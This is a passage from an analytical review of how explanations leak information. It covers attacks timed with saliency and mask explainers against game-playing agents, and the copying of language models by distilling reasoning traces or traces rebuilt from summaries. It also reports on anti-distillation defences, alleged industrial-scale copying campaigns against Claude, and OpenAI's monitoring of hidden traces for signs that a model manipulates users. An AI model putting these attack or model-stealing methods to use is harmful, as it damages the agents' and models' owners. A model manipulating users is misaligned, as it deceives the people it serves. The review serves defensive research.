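Interfering at random steps cut the win rate by 50 to 63 points. On the familiar agent, the explainer trained on one policy added 22.8 points to the drop, and the one trained on several policies added 31.0. These two increases are the most direct estimates of marginal leakage in these experiments.

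EDGE's 65.5 points in Pong are only about 11 more than the random attack achieved on the familiar agent. The four other explainers, at 20 to 30 points, did much worse than the random attack. This may be because all the interference is wasted when an explainer picks the wrong stretch of the game, while random steps are spread over the whole game. The comparison is rough because the results come from two papers. Both used Pong agents from the same public code, but the agents may not have been identical, and the random attack's effect varied by 13 points from one agent to another. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the damage in the EDGE attack on Pong came from the interference itself.

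An explanation of one policy can mislead an attacker about another. The explainer trained on one policy did 10 to 33 points worse than random when used on a policy it had not seen. The explainer trained on several policies was almost as effective against an agent with a new random seed as against one it had seen. An attacker who can train their own Pong agents could therefore learn when to attack even if nobody publishes an explanation of the target. This wouldn't work against a robot whose task the attacker can't simulate or film.

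### StateMask

EDGE and the Deep State Identifier infer a state's importance from predictions, whereas *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measures it by interfering with the agent. It trains a second network, the mask, to choose in each state whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. The mask learns to replace many actions without changing the agent's average return. A state is critical if the mask keeps the agent's action there.

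Write η for the expected discounted return. The mask's training aims to

minimise | η(masked agent) − η(original agent) |

while replacing at least a set share of the actions. Without that condition, the mask could reach a perfect score by never interfering. The absolute value also causes trouble, because training can swing back and forth between raising and lowering the return. Cheng and colleagues derive a substitute objective under which, in theory, the gap never grows from one update to the next. In tests on ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5% on average and by 15% at most.

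In Pong, the mask network marked steps as unimportant when the ball was moving towards the opponent, and did not interfere with the agent when the ball was coming back. Because the network's scores depend on the state, anyone who has the network can score each new state as it occurs, even in a game where events don't happen at fixed times.

Cheng and colleagues attacked agents in the same way as the EDGE team, but set the budget as a share of the steps in each game. They compared StateMask with EDGE, with LazyMDP, and with Value-max, which ranks states by their estimated value. This table shows the change in win rate in four of the ten games, including Breakthrough, a board game in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side:

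| Game and share of steps attacked | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10% | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| Pong, 30% | −71.1 | −70.1 | −62.6 | −86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 10% | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, 30% | −11.7 | −61.9 | −61.9 | −61.9 |
| StarCraft II, 10% | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |
| StarCraft II, 30% | −97.0 | −97.0 | −97.0 | −97.0 |
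| Breakthrough, 10% | −6.5 | −18.0 | −18.9 | −88.7 |
| Breakthrough, 30% | −26.3 | −42.7 | −36.0 | −98.3 |

When 10% of the steps were attacked, StateMask did the most damage in all ten games, though its lead ranged from almost nothing in Kick-And-Defend to 70 points in Breakthrough. At 30%, the methods often did similar damage. In StarCraft II, the agent lost 97 points with every method. Good timing therefore matters most to an attacker who can spoil only a few actions. An attacker who can spoil nearly a third of them may do just as well by choosing at random, but these experiments have no random control to confirm this.

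The LazyMDP column roughly represents an attacker who, like Lin and colleagues', relies on the agent's own preferences. Attacks guided by StateMask did 70 points more damage than those guided by LazyMDP in Breakthrough, but only 7 more in You-Shall-Not-Pass. A published StateMask explanation could therefore greatly help an attacker who already knows the action values, but how much depends on the game.

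EDGE's results also differed between the two papers. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, attacks using EDGE lowered the runner's result by 35.1 points in the original experiments. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, they lowered it by only 2.6 points, or 11.7 with 30% of the steps, even though Cheng and colleagues used the EDGE team's released code. The Pong results were nearly the same in both papers. The budgets differed, and possibly the agents did too, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rank explainers by figures from different papers.

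All these attacks force random actions on the agent, which is a weak form of interference. In Cart-Pole, forcing random actions at the 10% of steps that StateMask rated most important lowered the agent's score by 128 points out of a possible 500. Behzadan and Hsu's attacker forced the worst action instead, and similar agents lost almost all their points. Their attacker also learned when to intervene, so the choice of action may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that an attacker who knows which action to force has much less need for a ranking of steps by importance.

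### Choosing a target in a team

When several agents work together, the attacker also has to choose which one to disturb. Chen, Wang and colleagues extend the masking idea to this problem in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*. Their method, EMAI, gives each agent its own mask and trains the masks together to replace as many actions as possible without changing the team's reward. An agent is important at a given moment if its mask tends not to replace its action. In a StarCraft battle between 27 units and 30, EMAI identified the units on the flanks as important. These units were spreading out to surround the enemy.

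Chen and colleagues first replaced the chosen agent's actions with random ones at every step, and compared the change in reward with the change when they picked the agent at random. Across seven tasks, disrupting the agents that EMAI chose changed the reward between 1.22 and 4.34 times as much as disrupting randomly picked agents. The ratio was lowest in two football tasks, at 1.22 and 1.34. StateMask, adapted to teams, had a ratio of 0.74 in the 27-against-30 battle, so picking an agent at random would have been better.

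A separate attack added noise to the observations of the agent that each explainer chose. In all seven tasks, the team lost more reward when the agent was chosen by EMAI than by any of three other explainers. In one navigation task, it lost 23.6 points with EMAI and about 18 with each of the others, though the standard deviations were around 7. This attack is more realistic than most because the attacker doesn't need to control any agent's actions. But the experiment didn't include randomly chosen agents for comparison, so it is unknown how much the explanations helped the attacker.

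In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jieyu Lin and colleagues (2020) used the gradients of one StarCraft agent's network to work out how to alter the agent's observations. Their attacker needed access to the network, but published gradients might substitute for that access.

### Finding dangerous states

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent's behavior with a graph that a person can read. Each node stands for a group of similar states, and the arrows between nodes show the agent's actions and how often each action leads to each node. Each node also shows estimates of the reward the agent can expect from there and of the risk, which is the expected discounted cost of breaking a safety rule. For example, the graph would show roughly where a robot is most likely to crash.

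Shefin and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They built the graph from 500 runs and picked out the high-risk states. In 500 more runs, they forced harmful actions on the agent in those states, chosen by an adversarial policy trained beforehand to cause safety violations. The agent's safety score was the share of the maximum run length during which it acted safely. Attacking half of the high-risk states lowered this score by about 72%.

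The main results don't include an attack on randomly chosen states for comparison. The adversarial policy might have done much of this damage wherever it took over, so the full 72% can't be attributed to the explanation. The US research organisation MITRE offers an open-source toolkit, ARLIN, that helps developers find such weaknesses before they deploy an agent.

Dataset-level explanations could in principle guide a different attack, poisoning, which plants misleading records in the training data. A list of the most influential records would show the attacker what sort of record to imitate. The threat would be greatest if the owner keeps retraining the agent on outside data. The survey by Cheng, Yu and Xing cites a poisoning study on training from human feedback, where people's judgements of a model's answers serve as training data. None of the experiments above tests whether publishing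 such a list would make poisoning easier.

### How much publication would help

In most of these experiments, the attackers computed the explanations themselves. EDGE needs only recordings of the agent, and the Deep State Identifier needs only videos and results. StateMask needs to query the policy and run it in its environment. Anyone with the same access could produce the same explanation, so publishing it would save them work but wouldn't make a new attack possible.

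Published explanations could still save attackers a lot of work. An attacker must record thousands of games to get EDGE's 30 step numbers, which a publisher could print on one line. Training a mask took 20,000 steps in Pong, but 20 million in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 80 million in StarCraft II. Query limits offer no protection once the owner has released the mask, as with a published decision tree.

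An attacker's gain depends on the form of the explanation. The attacker can apply EDGE's list of step numbers directly to new games, and can use a mask network to score any state. A few recorded games with an importance score for each step help less, because the attacker has to work out how the scores apply to situations that aren't in the recordings. This is easy in Pong, where a person can see that the scores are high when the ball approaches the paddle, but the game is so simple that most people would have guessed this without the scores.

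Most of the attackers could also override the agent's actions. An attacker who can override a robot's actions can probably cause harm without an explanation, and needs good timing only if they must act rarely, for instance to avoid detection. Guo and colleagues consider altering observations physically unrealistic and present forced actions as an alternative, but taking over a robot's motors is hardly easier than interfering with its camera.

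An attacker who alters observations can also use a ranking of moments, but some attempts will fail. Behzadan and Hsu's altered states changed the agent's action at most about a third of the time. At that rate, 30 well-timed attempts would produce about 10 wrong actions. The results with forced actions therefore probably overstate what this attacker could achieve by causing random wrong actions with the same number of attempts.

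### Fidelity and the strength of attacks

Guo and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both attribute the success of their attacks to the high fidelity of their explanations. They measure fidelity as follows:

1. Take a recorded game and find the steps that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Pick the longest unbroken run of such steps.
3. Replay the game up to the start of that run, force random actions until it ends, and then let the agent finish the game.
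4. Compare the change in the result with the length of the run. A large change from a short run means high fidelity.

Like the fidelity test, the attack forces random actions at the top-ranked steps, so the two measure nearly the same thing, and an explainer that does well on one should do well on the other. StateMask has a further advantage in both because its training is built around the effect of random actions. The main difference, as Guo and colleagues point out, is that the fidelity test replays the games that the explainer has explained, while the attack takes place in new ones. Their results therefore show that the important moments carry over to new games, but not that attackers benefit from an explanation that is more accurate in other ways, such as about the agent's reasons for an action.

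The team experiments are a somewhat more independent test, because Chen and colleagues measured fidelity with random actions and then attacked with noisy observations. EMAI had the highest fidelity and produced the strongest attack in all seven tasks. But among the other three explainers, the most faithful one produced the strongest attack in only four of the seven tasks, and chance would give two or three. In the 27-against-30 battle, StateMask had the lowest fidelity of the three and produced the strongest attack. The differences between these three explainers were mostly small compared with the spread of the results, so they are weak evidence for or against a link between fidelity and attack strength.

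The xSRL attack suggests that a rough explanation can be enough to guide an attack. The graph of the undisturbed agent predicted the agent's actions correctly only 63% of the time, and the graph's risk estimates had a normalised error of 44.5%. The attack still worked, probably because the attacker only needed to know the general area of danger and had a trained adversary to choose the actions.

An explanation can also mislead an attacker. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims that researchers had made about Atari agents using saliency maps. They changed parts of the game to see whether the agents responded as the maps suggested, and found that the maps were often a poor guide to what drove the agents' behaviour. An attacker who trusted such a map could put all their effort into altering something the agent ignores.

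In that case, the marginal leakage would be negative. For example, Liu and colleagues trained an explainer on one Pong policy, and using it on other policies was worse than choosing at random. But an owner can't rely on a misleading explanation for protection, because an attacker who can practise on a few games will notice that it doesn't help and stop using it. Only an attacker with a single chance would have to trust it without testing it.

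### An experiment that would measure the leakage

None of these studies compares the same attacker with and without an explanation that the owner has published. To do so, researchers could give three attackers the same budget, the same recordings of the target and the same way of altering its observations. They would differ only in how they choose their moments:

- The first chooses at random.
- The second uses the best ranking they can compute from the recordings, or from agents they train themselves.
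- The third has all of that and the published explanation as well.

The marginal leakage is how much more the third attacker reduces the win rate than the better of the other two. Suppose the three attackers reduced it by 50, 70 and 78 points. The third attacker's lead over the first would be 28 points, but the second attacker gained 20 of those without the owner's help, so the marginal leakage would be 8 points. The researchers could then repeat the test with more recordings to see who gains most from publication. The leakage would presumably shrink as the second attacker's ranking improved.

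The experiment would need many games. These studies usually run 500 games per attacker. With win rates near 50%, the difference between two attackers' win rates would then have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 games each, that limit falls to about 3 points. The researchers should also test several separately trained agents, because the effect of random interference varied widely among the agents Liu and colleagues attacked.

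A second version of the experiment could use people as the attackers. Shefin and colleagues showed different kinds of explanation to 270 participants and asked them to predict what an agent would do and whether it would reach its goal safely. A new study could ask a similar group to make the agent fail, and give the explanation to only half of them. This would test whether people can use a readable explanation to attack the agent.

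## What deployed language models show about publishing reasoning

Researchers have come closer to measuring the added risk from publishing explanations in the case of language models. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if the developer publishes that reasoning, competitors can train their own models on it.

### Reasoning traces as explanations

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward might be 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if it isn't. Through this training the model learns to write intermediate steps before its answer, often using thousands of tokens. These steps are its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

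A trace may not reflect what produced the answer, even if it resembles an explanation because a reader can follow it from the problem to the answer. A reward for correct answers doesn't require the steps to describe accurately how the network reached them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, makes the same reservation when it describes traces as a way to understand the model's thought process, "assuming it is faithful and legible".

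### Why some developers hide traces

OpenAI showed o1's users a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. It wanted to monitor the traces, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user, and it thought monitoring would work only if it didn't train the model to make its traces acceptable. It didn't want users to see the unfiltered text that might result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI didn't want other models to be trained on o1's reasoning.

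Summaries have since become common. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that the interfaces of GPT, Claude and Gemini models all return them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that one reason is to make stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. Other developers show the full text, as DeepSeek does with R1, so researchers can use that model to test what hiding the traces would achieve.

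### How much a trace adds to copying

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a form of imitation learning:

1. Send the teacher a large set of problems and save its traces and answers.
2. Have the student predict the teacher's text one token at a time.
3. Adjust the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable. For a text of N tokens, this means minimising −(1/N) Σ log p(token | problem and earlier tokens).

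A student model trained on reasoning traces learns to write similar steps before it answers, while one trained only on answers has to learn from whatever working the answers contain.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the difference using R1 as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the students, and R1's outputs on 10,000 problems. They also trained another model to write a plausible trace from a problem and its answer, with or without a summary. It learned from traces of a much weaker model than R1, so it represents an attacker who has never seen R1's traces.

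The table shows the percentage of problems the students solved afterwards. MATH500 contains competition maths, and JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and maths problems.

| Student's training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
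| Traces rebuilt from answers | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Traces rebuilt from summaries and answers | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| Real traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Training on real traces raised scores by 7 to 22 points more than training on answers alone. For Qwen, this gap overstates how much the traces reveal beyond the answers, because training on answers alone made the model worse. An attacker who noticed this would keep the original Qwen, and training on real traces beat that model by only 1 point on MATH500, though by 15 points on JEEBench. The 1-point difference means little, because a score near 60% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points.

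Training on longer text does not fully explain the gains. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on the weaker model's own traces, it solved only 19.7% of JEEBench. Traces helped less with programming. On LiveCodeBench, Llama did worse after every kind of training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to differences in reasoning style and format.

Attackers who rebuilt traces gained between 5 and 8 points from having summaries as well as answers. Training directly on the summaries added at most 2.4 points over training on answers, so an owner who tested only the direct method would underestimate how much the summaries leak.

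Hiding traces has limited effect partly because the answers also contain reasoning. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini had to find a number that makes two vectors parallel. Its summary listed the steps without any numbers, but its final answer set out the equations and solved them.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden. Collecting 10,000 responses cost about $173. This time they used R1's traces to train the model that rebuilds reasoning. Qwen solved 43.7% of JEEBench after training on the rebuilt reasoning, compared with 27.6% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers. But training Qwen directly on R1's traces also gave 43.7%. An attacker who already has traces from an equally good model may therefore gain little from attacking another one. The risk is greater for the developer of a model much better than those with published traces.

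### Training the student further

An attacker can train the student further by reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that this nearly cancelled the protection that summaries gave. They used a small model to expand summaries into longer traces, and trained a Llama student with 3 billion parameters on the result. This student did worse than one trained on the full traces. After both students were trained further by reinforcement learning on maths problems, they performed almost equally well, and both did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning alone.

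Javaheri and colleagues suggest that distillation lets the student solve more kinds of problem at least occasionally, and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve them reliably. A rebuilt trace doesn't have to match the hidden one to help in this way. The researchers obtained similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

The student models were small and the tasks were all mathematical, so larger models or other tasks could give different results. The main comparison shows that summaries plus answers can be about as useful as full traces, but it doesn't show how much the summaries contributed, because it included no student trained on answers alone.

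### Traces altered to spoil copying

Another defence is to publish traces that lead to correct answers but make poor training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher picks its next token. The developer doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It calculates which change to the stand-in's weights would raise its error on a benchmark fastest, and keeps two copies, one with a small change of this kind and one without. Each possible next token then gets the score

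log p(token | teacher) / τ + λ × [log p(token | worsened copy) − log p(token | original copy)] / ε

where τ controls how random the teacher's choices are, ε is the size of the change to the weights, and λ is the strength of the defence. The teacher picks tokens with probability proportional to the exponential of their scores. Tokens that the worsened copy finds more likely get a bonus, and training on them should push a student in the same harmful direction. The defence requires running both copies of the stand-in for every token.

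In Savani and colleagues' tests on maths problems, the teacher still answered 70% correctly while its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The student and the stand-in came from different model families, so the developer didn't need to guess the attacker's model.

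The protection did not last in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments. They tested three strengths of the defence, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. After further reinforcement learning, students trained on the first two sets of traces did almost as well as a student trained on normal ones. The strongest setting still harmed the student, but mainly because the teacher had become so inaccurate. Javaheri and colleagues consider even the 10% loss too much for a commercial model.

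Other researchers rewrite the trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims to disrupt copying while keeping the content people need. It used human judgement, among other measures, to check that this content remained. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), rewritten traces reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, to about 10%, close to chance. These results may not hold after further training either. Javaheri and colleagues say that all earlier evaluations they know of stopped straight after distillation.

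An attacker can also ignore the altered traces. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method needs only correct answers, so altering the published reasoning wouldn't stop it.

### What users and researchers lose

OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding o1's reasoning traces had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the traces in its answers. Willison, a developer who builds software on language models, objected because he wants to be able to interpret what they do. Without the traces, a developer can see that an answer is wrong but may not be able to find the step where the reasoning failed.

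Outside researchers also can't do the monitoring that OpenAI describes. They can search a summary for signs of manipulation, but they can't check whether the summary left those signs out. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are typically about a quarter as long as the hidden traces, so they leave out a lot.

Altering traces has a different drawback. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) notes that unnatural traces make a teacher model less useful to legitimate users as well as to people trying to copy it. The two groups often want the same thing. In an example from Javaheri and colleagues, a mathematician and an attacker both ask for a proof, and removing steps harms both.

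Summaries make copying harder. Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries can also stop a model from revealing passwords and other secrets that appear in its reasoning.

### What companies and governments have reported

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls reasoning traces a prime target for copying. The most detailed public claims come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said DeepSeek and Moonshot had sought step-by-step reasoning. But over 13 million of the exchanges came from MiniMax, whose targets Anthropic listed as coding and the use of software tools.

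Anthropic's September report described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Reasoning traces, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | The target of the campaign |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Extracted for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Extracted for training |
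| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 770,609 exchanges used to clean up captured traces |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | None mentioned |

Most of the totals don't separate traces from ordinary answers, and none of them measure how much the copying improved anyone's model. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but the report doesn't say how large the gains were.

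Other companies have reported attacks on their models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. These reports make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm its figures.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April accused groups based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that names six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and lists the models each one targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

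The advisory adds official support for the accusation, but the agencies probably relied at least partly on records from the companies that were attacked, since those companies run the services. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies also claim that copying is the core of these Chinese companies' development strategy. Counts of exchanges can't establish that, because they don't show what the Chinese companies could have achieved without copying.

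In many of these cases, the attackers wanted reasoning that Anthropic had tried to hide. The incidents suggest that competitors value reasoning traces and that hiding them is an imperfect defence. They don't show how much more copying there would have been if Anthropic had published the traces.

### What carries over to control policies

None of the incidents above involves a published explanation of a control policy, such as one that plays Pong or moves a robot. This is weak evidence about whether such incidents happen, because the companies and agencies were reporting on language models.

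The experiments on traces are also weak evidence of how much a saliency map would help someone copy a Pong agent. A trace consists of the policy's own actions, so a student can imitate it directly. A saliency map is computed from the policy, and a student can learn from it only indirectly, for example by training to produce similar maps. Hiding a language model's trace resembles hiding a Pong agent's moves and showing only the final score. An attacker who sees a ranking of critical moments can usually already see the moves, so the ranking may add much less than a trace would.

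The studies measure how well the student performs, but not how often it makes the same mistakes as the teacher, so they provide little evidence about copying for reconnaissance. They also do not test whether a trace helps an attacker identify training data or choose when to interfere with an agent.

Their methods are more widely useful. One comparison in *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the teacher's answers fixed and changes only the source of the traces. Researchers could do the same for a control policy by training copies on identical recordings of its actions, some with saliency maps and some without. They should also let the copies keep training in a simulator, as Behzadan and Hsu did with Cart-Pole. Otherwise they might credit a defence with protection that disappears after further training.

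Even an unfaithful explanation may be unsafe to publish. Llama did about as well on JEEBench after training on rebuilt traces, whose reasoning was invented, as after training on R1's real traces. An explanation that misdescribes a control policy could likewise help someone train a good copy, as long as it points towards actions that work.

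## Limiting what an explanation reveals

An owner can limit leakage by giving explanations to fewer people, making them less detailed, adding noise to them, or changing how the model trains. Restricting access leaves the explanation intact, while the other defences reduce detail or accuracy somewhat. Most tests of these defences so far have used classifiers rather than reinforcement learning policies.

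### Restricting access

Showing explanations only to developers or an auditor gives outsiders no extra information. The explanations stay just as accurate, but ordinary users no longer get them. A milder restriction is to explain only states the owner has chosen. This blocks attacks that search for revealing inputs, such as Milli and colleagues' gradient search.

Query limits slow an attacker down. Shokri and colleagues needed about 3.7 million queries to recover nearly all of their dog and fish pictures from influence explanations. At 100 explanations a day, that would take one account about 100 years. But an attacker who split the work among 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic linked to the copying of Claude, would need less than two days. The effectiveness of a per-account limit therefore depends on how well the owner can detect false accounts.

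Query limits are useless once the owner has released a tree or mask network. They also do not stop attacks that need only one query, such as recovering a linear model from a single gradient.

### Coarser explanations

Publishing only the few most important features hides the rest of the model's weights, but some attacks still work. AUTOLYCUS, for example, copies classifiers using only the top three features.

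Rounding also gives little protection when the model is simple. If a linear model has a weight of 0.137 and the owner publishes 0.14, a copy with the rounded weight will behave almost identically. Rounding would be more effective against the exact search for jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, because small jumps would disappear.

What an owner leaves out of an explanation should depend on the attack. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes an attack that reduces each explanation to one number, such as the sum of the absolute values of its scores. The attacker trains shadow models with and without a given record, compares this number between the two groups, and checks which group the target model resembles. Rescaling every explanation so that its absolute values add up to 1 would make that sum the same for every record. But rescaling doesn't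 change the order of the pixels, so it wouldn't stop Liu and colleagues' attack, which alters the highest-ranked pixels first.

An agent's owner could publish the important stretches of a run instead of a score for each step. Suppose a run has 200 steps, of which 30 are critical, and an attacker can interfere 30 times. An attacker with the exact list hits all 30 critical steps. If the owner reveals only that they lie within a certain block of 100 steps, an attacker choosing at random within that block hits 9 on average, compared with 4.5 when choosing at random from the whole run with no explanation. The coarser explanation still helps the attacker, but much less, and it makes the exact mistake harder for a developer to find.

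A summary in words, such as "the agent struggles when the ball comes off the wall at a steep angle", removes the step numbers but may still describe the weakness well enough for a person to exploit it. None of the attacks on agents has used a coarser ranking or a summary. The closest evidence comes from language models, where summaries of hidden reasoning gave little lasting protection against copying.

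### Adding noise

If the owner adds fresh random noise to each explanation, an attacker can request the same explanation repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging a hundred answers reduces the noise to a tenth. The owner could return the same noisy answer every time, but the attacker could then ask about slightly different inputs.

Noise also fails if the owner adds it to the wrong output. MemGuard is a defence that alters a classifier's confidence scores to mislead membership inference attacks. Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, tested it against Liu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the attack using SmoothGrad had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 both with and without MemGuard. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of members and non-members identified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. As the attacker removed important pixels, the altered scores apparently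 still fell in a pattern that revealed membership.

Another approach is to train the noise against an attacker. *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) trains two networks together. One learns to reconstruct the original image from its explanation, while the other learns to add noise that makes reconstruction harder without changing the explanation too much. In tests on face images, this made people much harder to recognise in the reconstructions. A similar defence might suit a home robot with a camera. However, training against one attack network doesn't guarantee protection against a different one.

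### Matching the noise to the user

The owner could also add more noise to the explanations given to users who look suspicious, and eventually block them. *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game between a provider and a user who may be honest or malicious. The malicious user wants to find the threshold for Shokri and colleagues' gradient-variance attack.

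The provider keeps an estimate, π, of the probability that the user is honest, and uses it to decide how much noise to add. The malicious user decides when to stop asking and attack. By waiting longer, the malicious user can learn more but risks being blocked.

Kumari and colleagues represent the variance of successive explanations by geometric Brownian motion, a random process often used for share prices:

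dX = μX dt + σX dW

X is the variance, μ is its average growth rate, σ is the size of its random fluctuations, and dW is a random shock. The provider blocks the user if the variance reaches an upper boundary, U(π). The malicious user keeps asking for explanations while the variance is below a lower boundary, L(π), and sometimes stops to attack when it is above L(π). Kumari and colleagues work out conditions under which there is exactly one pair of boundaries where neither side gains by changing its own.

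In simulations of the game with four gradient-based explanation methods and five datasets, the attacker's chances of success depended on the explanation method, the number of input features, the size of the model and how long it had been trained.

The model's assumptions limit its use as a practical defence. Kumari and colleagues assume that a malicious user's queries make the variance drift upwards, but leave open how the user would choose them. Their formula for updating π also seems wrong. As printed, it is

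π = 1 / (1 + (1 − π₀)R)

where π₀ is the earlier estimate and R is a probability. Since (1 − π₀)R is never more than 1, π can't fall below one half while the user is still asking, however suspicious the provider was to begin with. Bayes' rule would give π₀ / (π₀ + (1 − π₀)R).

Blocking users whose explanations have high variance would also affect honest users. Variance tends to be high near the decision boundary, so a bank might refuse to explain its decision to an applicant who narrowly missed getting a loan.

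### Differential privacy

The defences so far may stop known attacks, but they don't limit what a new attack could learn. Differential privacy does. Let M be a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and releases something, such as a model or an explanation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

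A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ, usually tiny, allows for a small chance that the main limit fails.

For example, suppose an explanation has a 0.20 probability of naming age as the most important feature when the data excludes a certain patient. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including the patient can raise this probability to at most 0.20 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.221. Someone who sees the explanation therefore learns very little about whether the data includes the patient.

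The definition also limits membership advantage for every possible attacker. When δ is 0, the limit is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1):

| ε | Largest factor by which one record can change a probability | Largest possible membership advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.999 |

At ε = 8, the differential privacy guarantee rules out almost nothing. Real attackers may still learn far less than it allows, but that has to be tested.

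An algorithm can meet the definition by adding noise in proportion to the most that one record can change the result. Suppose an explanation is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over 1,000 patients. Replacing one patient changes the average by at most 0.001. For ε = 0.1, adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 is enough. With only 50 patients, the scale would have to be 0.2, which could hide most real differences. Useful private explanations are therefore much easier to produce from large datasets.

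Differential privacy protects individual records but doesn't stop someone from copying the model, so an accurate private model can be just as useful to a thief as a non-private one.

### Private explanations and their budget

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, apply this idea to linear explanations like LIME's. Their method uses an explanation dataset, a collection of records together with the classifier's answers. These records often come from the training data. The method works as follows:

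1. Start with any list of feature weights.
2. Calculate how to change the weights so that they fit the classifier's answers better, giving more importance to records close to the input.
3. Add random noise to this calculation and adjust the weights.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then publish the weights.

The rule that gives nearby records more weight also prevents any single record from changing the calculation in step 2 by more than 1/m, where m is the number of records. This limit determines how much noise is needed.

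Every explanation uses up some privacy, so the owner sets a total budget for ε and stops giving explanations when it runs out. The simplest method is to add up the ε of every explanation. At 0.01 each, 1,500 explanations would use 15, which gives no meaningful protection. A more careful calculation, which accounts for how unlikely the losses are to all reach their maximum together, gives a total of about 2 but adds 0.00001 to δ. If users might share their explanations, a single budget has to cover all of them.

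Patel and colleagues use less of the privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations. If a new input is very close to one already explained, the method can return the old explanation without using any of the budget. Otherwise, it looks for an earlier explanation that fits the new input fairly well and starts from that, which requires fewer noisy steps. In tests with 4,500 queries on census records and another 4,500 on film reviews, fewer than 100 in each group needed the full 300 steps. The method used most of its budget on roughly the first 100 queries. Once the budget is gone, the owner can still build new explanations entirely from old ones, though the new ones are less accurate.

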